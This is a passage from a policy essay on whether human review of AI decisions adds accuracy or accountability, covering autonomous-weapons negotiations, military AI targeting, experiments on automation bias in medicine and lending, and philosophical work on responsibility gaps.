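- making sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

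The first of these calls for a person's judgment, but that person could assess the legal effects in advance, for a whole operation. The last doesn't guarantee a human veto, because a weapon that shuts itself down after an hour would satisfy it.

Under the draft's provisions on competence, states should make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations by testing it, including in realistic simulations, and by training operators and the chain of command. States should also reduce automation bias "as much as possible", a duty found in few civilian laws other than the EU's AI Act. However, the draft has no requirement to measure the bias, so a state could claim to have met this duty just by distributing written guidance.

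The experts met again from 31 August to 4 September 2026. An automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows how much they disputed single words. Australia wanted "realistic" put back before "simulations". The United Kingdom suggested requiring simulations only "when necessary", because other methods might establish how a weapon would perform. That is a fair point about the weapon, but engineering tests can't show how an operator behaves when the weapon presents a false target and she has ten seconds to respond. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with such technology, asked for "must" instead of "should" in the paragraphs on bias.

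Delegates also discussed whether a weapon's behaviour had to be predictable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch had objected when an earlier draft dropped similar language. The terms were back by September. Mexico welcomed them as a basis for meaningful human control, while the United Kingdom warned that none of them has a distinct legal meaning. An operator who can't predict what a weapon will do has little to base her judgment on, so this dispute matters more to her role than the choice between "meaningful" and "appropriate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the report the group adopted as heavily watered down.

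### The November conference

The treaty's members held their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold, who favours a binding treaty, reports that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states would have accepted a one-year deadline.

The United States and Russia have long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and there is a reasonable argument for this. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon, and the December draft itself confirms that they apply fully to autonomous ones. On this view, a new treaty would mostly repeat states' existing obligations or restrict weapons that armies could use lawfully.

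Supporters of new rules reply that the obligations are too general. Human Rights Watch complained that the draft's first five prohibitions and requirements largely restate existing law, and asked for specific bans, including one on autonomous weapons that target people. Existing law prohibits attacks on civilians, but it doesn't settle whether a person must see each target, how long she needs or what she must know about the software. A general treaty duty also evidently doesn't ensure that states carry it out. Ukraine's delegate said that some states that have joined the protocol requiring legal reviews of new weapons have no procedure for them, while some that haven't joined have effective ones.

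The conference decides by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. Løvold describes how the text weakened during the final days:

1. Delegates put the proposal's main parts in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
2. A "framework protocol" appeared on Friday, became a "protocol", and then became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
3. At about two on Saturday morning, a new text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
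4. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had gone.

States agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its content and legal force open. The United States or Russia can therefore still block a binding protocol, and "context-appropriate human judgement and control" does not yet bind any state. Campaigners called the result an empty agreement, and Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

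The United States and China also discussed human control that month, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even if both governments meant it, "involved" could mean a general approving a campaign or an operator checking each target.

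### How fast people approve targets

Most of what is publicly known about human review in war concerns software that recommends targets to people, not weapons that choose their own targets. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover this software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. The Swedish conflict research institute SIPRI (2025) finds that both kinds of technology affect the role of humans in targeting.

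In a sworn declaration, which Just Security quotes, the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven, the military's main AI targeting platform. During the American war against Iran in 2026, Maven helped the military send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", an average of one target about every three minutes. Many teams can work at once, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target.

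Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The statement may be true but uninformative, since Cigna's doctors also made the final decision on every claim that PxDx flagged. Congress could ask for more detail, but Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he didn't have a clear enough view to know whether a person always approved strikes. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

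In the first days of the war, a strike hit a school in southern Iran and killed more than 170 civilians, according to local authorities. US officials told Reuters that American forces were probably involved. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, though the Pentagon had not published a completed investigation by July. If those reports are right, people had the information they needed to stop the strike, and more human control over the software wouldn't have been enough to prevent it.

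The best-known claim about review times comes from an April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine* by the journalist Yuval Abraham. He reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, alleged that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft later shortened this to "a few seconds".

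The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described its software as a tool for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. The two accounts contradict each other on the central question, and only records of individual decisions could settle it. There is better evidence that such software exists than there is for how long officers spent on each name.

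Abraham's sources also alleged that the military allowed wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. If so, the military knew roughly how often the machine was wrong. About 100 of every 1,000 people marked would not have been militants, and an officer who checked only their sex would have cleared only the women. The reported check did not test whether officers could identify the men marked by mistake.

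On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that AI leaves people less time to intervene as it takes on more of the work of identifying and recommending targets. The hearing appears to be the one described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which put Abraham's article on its record. The commission's five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. Their warning is plausible, but they could not supply the Pentagon's data on how long its officers take over a recommendation or how often they reject one.

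### Trained operators, tested weapons

| Rule or text | Status | Contribution assumed | Competence required | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force; update ordered in June 2026 | Judgment, possibly before the weapon selects a target | Certified training on the system | Of the weapon, with a demonstration that people can exercise judgment |
| Senate committee's draft | Apparently not law by early December 2026 | Judgment, a veto and "ultimate human responsibility" | Not detailed beyond appropriate human judgment | Realistic testing of the weapon; a repository of incidents |
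| Nuclear launch ban in the same draft | The same | Judgment, perhaps moral standing | None specific to the ban | None |
| Geneva draft of December 2025 | Provisional and not binding | Judgment and accountability | Training in the weapon's capabilities and limits | Of the weapon, with realistic simulations |

In these texts, the person's main role is to add judgment. The Geneva draft also has a separate section on accountability, which requires states to ensure individual accountability because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Moral standing appears more often in the arguments for the rules than in the rules themselves. Human Rights Watch, for instance, objects that weapons that target people violate their dignity.

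The directive comes closest to testing the operator's judgment. Before the military fields a reviewed weapon, officials must verify a demonstration of the weapon together with its displays and training. The directive also lists "human error" and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure that developers must minimise, so evaluators would have good reason to study how operators behave. But officials verify only that the system and training *allow* people to exercise judgment. Like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the directive sets a standard of capability, and it does not specify a minimum share of wrong targets that operators must reject.

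Some of the senators' bills go a little further. Adam Schiff's would require assessments of how people and machines interact, and tests with a realistic civilian presence. A bill from Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would make the department study when AI improves or weakens its personnel's performance. Elissa Slotkin's would require evidence that a system using force makes no more errors than trained human operators. The department couldn't apply that standard without measuring the operators too. In an early test of Maven, analysts identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, while the software managed 60 per cent, and only 30 per cent in snow. Such a comparison measures how well people do the task alone, but not how many of the software's mistakes they notice after seeing its answer.

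Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the law of AI targeting, argues that current model evaluations don't adequately assess how people work with AI under stress or how much they over-rely on it. A military exercise could assess both if it included false targets among the correct ones. Without false targets, an operator who approved every target without looking would get a perfect score.

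## Whether reviewers catch errors: the experimental evidence

A law that relies on a reviewer's judgment assumes that she rejects a machine's wrong outputs more often than its right ones. Few of the institutions these laws govern have data on whether reviewers do. Researchers have tested it by giving people a mix of right and wrong advice and counting how often they follow each kind.

### How a reviewer can add errors

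Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong outputs, which is her catch rate, and overturns a share *f* of its right ones, which is her false override rate. She removes more errors than she creates only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If a model gets 50 of 1,000 loan decisions wrong, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors corrects 20. If she also overturns 3 per cent of the 950 right decisions, she creates about 28 new errors, and the total rises from 50 to about 58. She would break even if she overturned about 2.1 per cent of the right decisions (20 ÷ 950).

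This limit tightens as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right outputs to spoil.

| System's error rate | Break-even false override rate, if she catches 40% of errors | The same, if she catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.81% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.08% |

By the same inequality, a reviewer helps only if the model's error rate is above *f* / (*c* + *f*). For the reviewer in the example, that threshold is 7 per cent, so she would help with a model that was wrong 10 per cent of the time but not with one that was wrong 5 per cent of the time. A reviewer who overturns right and wrong outputs at the same rate helps only if the model is wrong more than half the time.

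The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they often aren't. If all 1,000 decisions were refusals, the reviewer would overturn 20 wrongful refusals and approve about 28 applicants who won't repay. These overrides are worth making if a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a bad loan. The calculation also assumes that overriding a wrong output always produces the right one, and it leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time.

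The least realistic assumption is probably that *c* and *f* stay the same as the system improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who rarely sees an error may stop looking for them. But she may also override the system less often as she learns to trust it, which would lower *f*.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias lowers the catch rate. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that look for flaws in software, summarises the research on people and distinguishes two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because the software recommended it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software didn't flag it. People can also distrust a machine too much, often after false alarms, which raises the false override rate.

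Some experiments measure automation bias poorly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, measured it by how often participants agreed with the AI, but agreeing with good advice is not a bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases in which someone switched from a correct initial judgment to the AI's wrong answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, also counts switches to wrong advice. Counting switches misses errors of omission.

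In the 2023 mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites, radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestions they saw were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the 27 radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

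The inexperienced readers therefore corrected about 20 per cent of the wrong suggestions and departed from about 20 per cent of the right ones. At those rates, they would improve on a system only if it was wrong more than about half the time. The very experienced readers would improve on one that was wrong more than about 28 per cent of the time. These thresholds are rough, because the readers chose among several categories and radiologists often disagree about neighbouring ones.

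Errors of omission can be just as serious. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71 per cent when working alone and 39 per cent when using the AI. A rule requiring doctors to check the software's flags would not help these patients, because the software did not flag their cancers.

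People also defer to other people. In another experiment in the review, doctors received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount either way. This is another reason for the two people who verify a face match under the EU's AI Act to work separately.

### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

In a 2023 crossover experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for ruptured ligaments in 200 knee scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, with a 14-day break in between. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent.

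In the published breakdown of the 8,000 assisted readings, the AI was wrong in about 9.1 per cent, and the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of those. They were wrong in only about 0.7 per cent of the readings the AI got right. At those rates, review removes more errors than it adds as long as the AI is wrong in more than about 1 per cent of readings. The clinicians and the AI together made fewer errors than either did alone.

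Automation bias still occurred. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong diagnosis. These cases made up 45.5 per cent of all mistakes in the assisted round. On scans the AI got wrong, the clinicians' accuracy was about 77 per cent without the AI and 67 per cent with it.

Clinicians without specialist training gained the most from the AI, improving from 79.0 to 95.5 per cent, but they also followed its mistakes most often. Specialists followed some too. Before the test, the researchers showed all the clinicians examples of wrong diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the AI when its stated confidence was low, but wrong diagnoses with low confidence still misled them. When the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, all of them denied that the AI had misled them, so a hospital would have learned very little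 by asking its doctors whether they were reviewing the AI properly.

The setting was artificial, since the clinicians looked for one injury, treated no patients and spent an average of 9.4 seconds on each assisted scan. They may have caught so many errors partly because they also saw each patient's medical history, whereas the AI worked from the scan.

### Comparing the pair with the machine alone

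If a human review mandate is meant to add judgment, the person and the machine together have to do better than the machine alone. Evidence that people do better with AI than without it doesn't show this. If the two together do worse than the machine alone, removing the person would reduce errors.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare studies that used different scales, they measured differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

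The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one experiment, with equally accurate AI, illustrate this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
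| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, people corrected far more of the AI's errors than they introduced, but in the hotel review task they introduced more than they corrected, so the AI would have done better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review works best on tasks where people outperform the AI, and there will be fewer such tasks as AI improves.

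The data behind that analysis are now old, and most of the systems weren't generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) describe a system of AI agents they have since built to find, read and combine new experiments involving generative AI. Its October 2026 results cover 420 papers and show a similar pattern. People did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

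Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects can be used for the comparison with the better performer, because most experimenters didn't test the AI alone. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so a bank can't infer from the average whether its own loan officers help.

### Overseers and a discriminatory AI

The EU justifies human oversight partly as a protection against discrimination, and its Joint Research Centre tested whether it works as one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one person from each of 12 pairs of real people, who had earlier done arithmetic for money or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person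 they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. They lost this preference with the fair AI and discriminated against women with the discriminatory one. The fair AI did not remove their bias based on nationality.

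Yet the professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, or undue distrust, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences.

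The payments complicate the result because they gave professionals a financial reason to follow the discriminatory models, which were more accurate than the fair ones (about 91 or 92 per cent compared with 84.5 per cent). This incentive resembles those in real employment, however. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An instruction to watch for discrimination may achieve little if the reviewer's bonus depends on ignoring it.

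### Doctors with language models

A language model gives a doctor reasons as well as an answer, which could make its errors easier or harder to catch. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

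The physicians decided when to consult the model and what to ask, rather than reviewing a finished diagnosis, so the trial is an imperfect test of a human-review mandate. It still shows that a person can have access to better answers and not use them. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so doctors have less room to improve on them.

Another randomised trial tested 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Some received AI suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than colleagues who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it did not fully protect the doctors from the errors. This is a problem for laws that treat general training as proof that someone can oversee AI competently.

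*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes an experiment with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely and wrong advice made them less likely than without AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient, and also reports a sign of over-reliance.

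The strongest favourable evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which randomised more than 105,000 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent without increasing the rate of false alarms. The trial is excellent evidence that AI helps radiologists, but it doesn't measure what radiologists add to the AI, because no group of women was screened by AI alone.

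### Whether laboratories underrate professionals

Defenders of human review can argue that these experiments underestimate professionals. A radiologist at work knows that a patient may die if she is careless, can ask a colleague, and has months to learn how a system tends to behave. The mammogram experiment put no patients at risk, used a simulated AI, and gave wrong suggestions in 30 per cent of the main test. Many other experiments recruit crowdworkers online for small payments. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

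Some evidence from real clinics supports the reply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. If those doctors had been copying its assessments, their notes should have looked different from other doctors' notes, but a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

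Laboratory experiments can also overstate how well reviewers catch errors. A participant who sees a wrong suggestion every few minutes has a reason to stay alert, whereas a doctor whose system is wrong once in 500 cases may go weeks without seeing a mistake. Participants also usually have time to look at each case, unlike Cigna's medical directors. Professionals took part in many of the least encouraging studies, including the breast-screening readers, the 44 trained doctors and the bankers in the EU experiment.

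The effect in ordinary work could therefore be larger or smaller than in the laboratory. Experience seems to help. The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, but still missed more than half of them.

### Whether using AI erodes the skill

The best-known evidence that using AI erodes a reviewer's ability to do the task unaided comes from a 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during the procedure. Budzyń and colleagues, whose results Sánchez reports, compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

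Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. The fall is large enough to matter to patients and is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers did not randomise anyone, and the patients examined without AI after the software arrived may have differed from those examined before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

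A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, not significantly different from their starting rate after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

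The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are statistically compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, so they don't rule out a loss similar to the Polish one. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. An earlier trial found that AI helps doctors detect adenomas of that size, so doctors' ability to find these small adenomas without AI might decline first.

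Other researchers have found that doctors can learn from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six people. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results a "reassuring signal".

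Whether people lose skill probably depends on how they use the AI. In colonoscopy, the doctor still searches the bowel herself while the software prompts her. A loan officer who only approves a model's decisions gets less practice, and the colonoscopy studies can't show how long she could still assess an application unaided.

### When people do help

People are most likely to improve on a machine when they have information it lacks. The clinicians in the knee study had the medical histories, and a loan officer may know about savings missing from the model's data. A reviewer who sees only the machine's inputs can improve on it only by weighing them more accurately, and the AI was often better at that in the experiments.

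Dividing the work between people and AI may also help. In most experiments, the AI recommends a complete decision and a person accepts or rejects it, which is also what many mandates require. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they warn that this is only an association, since the experiments may have differed in other ways.

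Reviewers need enough time, and checking has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI's labels corrected fewer errors when each correction took extra effort. More time alone may not be enough, as *Stuck on Suggestions* notes conflicting results from studies of time pressure. According to the research in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A radiologist can quickly look at a spot that the software has circled, but a teacher checking an AI's mark for an essay has to do most of the marking again.

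Feedback matters because people judge their own reliance on a machine poorly, as the knee study showed. The professionals in the EU experiment complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had been right, and they asked for guidance on when to override. A radiologist may eventually learn from a biopsy that she was wrong to dismiss a warning, but a school or an insurer may have to arrange such feedback, for example by having experts decide a sample of cases again.

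Finally, a reviewer can form her own opinion before she sees the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But she then has to do the whole task herself, which removes much of the time saved by automation, and she may become attached to her first answer. The GPT-4 trial's researchers suggested, but did not test, that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions because they contradicted a first impression. An independent first opinion could therefore raise both the catch rate and the false override rate, and whether it reduces errors overall would depend on how often the system is wrong.

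Another approach is to hide the machine's advice when it is likely to mislead. In the knee study, the researchers estimated that withholding the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 41.7 per cent of the cases in which it misled a clinician, and lost only 3.2 per cent of those in which it corrected one. Total mistakes would have fallen by 8.6 per cent. They calculated this from the clinicians' unaided answers and did not rerun the test. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied a similar method for systems that are less accurate for some groups of patients, and concluded that it can improve how well people and AI perform together. When the system withholds its advice, the clinician has no output to review and makes the diagnosis unaided.

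## Whether a human's presence supplies accountability or moral standing

A human reviewer who doesn't make decisions more accurate might still be worth having, either because someone must be accountable for the decision or because only a person has the moral standing to make it. Experiments that measure reviewers' error rates don't test either reason, so they can't by themselves refute a mandate based on them. However, a person can be present without providing accountability or moral standing.

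### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the central problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). When an ordinary machine causes harm, people can usually blame the manufacturer for a defect or the operator for misuse. Matthias argued that a machine that learns can cause harm for which neither is to blame. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
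2. A machine that learns from experience can come to behave in ways that its manufacturer and operator could not have predicted.
3. They therefore lack the necessary control over some of what it does.
4. The machine isn't a moral agent, so nobody is responsible for the resulting harm.

Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asks who would be to blame if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and the commander who ordered the mission did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because fighting justly requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths.

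Requiring a person to approve each strike doesn't by itself solve the problem, because the first step of the argument applies to that person as well. If she can't tell whether the target is a tank or a bus, investigators can identify her as the person who approved the strike, but she isn't to blame for it. Under the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons, nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but that doesn't resolve this difficulty.

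Some philosophers reply that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they couldn't predict the result. A man who lets a dangerous dog roam is responsible if it bites someone, even though he couldn't know whom it would bite. Likewise, a bank that knows its model wrongly refuses 5 per cent of good applicants can't treat each wrongful refusal as a surprise. This seems right for most of the systems that mandates cover, since the organisations using them know, or could find out, roughly how often they fail. It leaves a gap in responsibility only for harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

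Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. That would give victims someone to hold to account, though agreeing to take the blame doesn't put a person at fault. The proposal also fits a general much better than a loan officer, who may have agreed only because the job required it.

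Simpson and Müller (2016) accept in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that some deaths may be nobody's fault. They think it matters more whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, which makes regulating its design a public responsibility. On their view, an army doesn't need to find someone culpable for every error, so it has no reason to station a person beside the machine to take the blame.

The law can also hold people accountable for harm that was not their fault. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, cites Helen Nissenbaum's view that a person can be accountable for harm that her subordinate, pet or machine caused, even if she did nothing wrong. A bank could likewise owe the applicant an explanation and compensation for harm its model caused. This would provide much of the missing accountability without a human reviewer.

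### What makes blame fair

Lechterman describes another view, on which a person can be accountable only for things she is responsible for, and even then, blaming her may be unfair. His example is a victim of long psychological trauma who commits a crime. The act was hers and she meant it, but the trauma may have damaged her moral faculties so much that full blame would be wrong.

It is fair to blame a reviewer for an error only if she could have got the information that would reveal it and changed the result in time. She must also have been able to object without losing her job or making some other sacrifice that nobody could reasonably ask of her.

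Ignorance alone doesn't excuse a reviewer. Cigna's medical directors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, so they could not have known whether a particular blood test was necessary. But they knew they hadn't read the file, and they could have declined to sign. Their ignorance excuses them only if the company gave them no practical way to read the files or to refuse.

The case of the operator in Uber's self-driving car is harder. The car's warning came too late for her to brake, but she could have been watching the road before then. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* attributes her distraction to "vigilance decrement", the decline in people's ability to notice problems while they passively monitor a machine. If almost anyone's attention would lapse in that job, Uber bears much of the blame for designing it that way. The operator may still deserve some blame,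 because Htin says she was watching a television programme, which is different from letting her mind wander. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide.

The taxonomy of failures by Chiodo and colleagues suggests that the reviewer may often not be the main cause. Only one of its five categories concerns the human, and it covers problems such as fatigue and lack of courage. The others are the machine, the workflow, the interface and outside pressures, such as inappropriate workplace requirements. Chiodo and colleagues don't estimate how common each type is, but an investigator who looks only at the reviewer would miss the other four categories.

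A mandate should also specify whom the person must answer to. Lechterman, following Jeremy Waldron, distinguishes accountability for a wrong from accountability to someone who has delegated a task. The World Bank, for instance, answers closely to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Cigna's doctors similarly answered far more directly to the company than to the patients whose claims they refused.

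### Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone

The car part called a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the system at the operator's expense. It happens when people attribute responsibility to someone who had only limited control. One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979:

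1. Two maintenance workers who were trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started.
2. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as designed, but then jammed open, and cooling water drained out.
3. Backup water couldn't get through, because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed the mistake.
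4. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps.
5. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

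Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. They had enough control to override the last automatic safeguard, and they did so, but they lacked correct information, and other people were responsible for that. The plant's designers had left important readings off the control panel, and its managers had known about the clogged filters for weeks but kept the reactor running. Elish chose this case to illustrate the idea, so it can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. It does show that the power to override, which many mandates emphasise, isn't enough to make blame fair.

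A legal mandate can put someone in the same position. Suppose a statute requires a nurse to approve every treatment a program recommends, and the hospital gives her thirty seconds and an unexplained score. If a patient dies, the record will show that she approved the treatment. The hospital can say it complied with the statute, and the software company can say the nurse made the final decision. Htin argues that a regulator who requires a task that people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty.

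Companies have already used the doctor's final say as a defence. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama about a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That may have been the right result if the doctors could have assessed the tool's findings. If they couldn't, the agreement moved the risk to people who had little power to reduce it.

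### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature tried to limit this defence in 2026. AB 2575, by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, cleared its final vote on 31 August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. The text he received, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred a company that developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical decision support system from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was a "superseding cause". A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm, so that the defendant is not liable.

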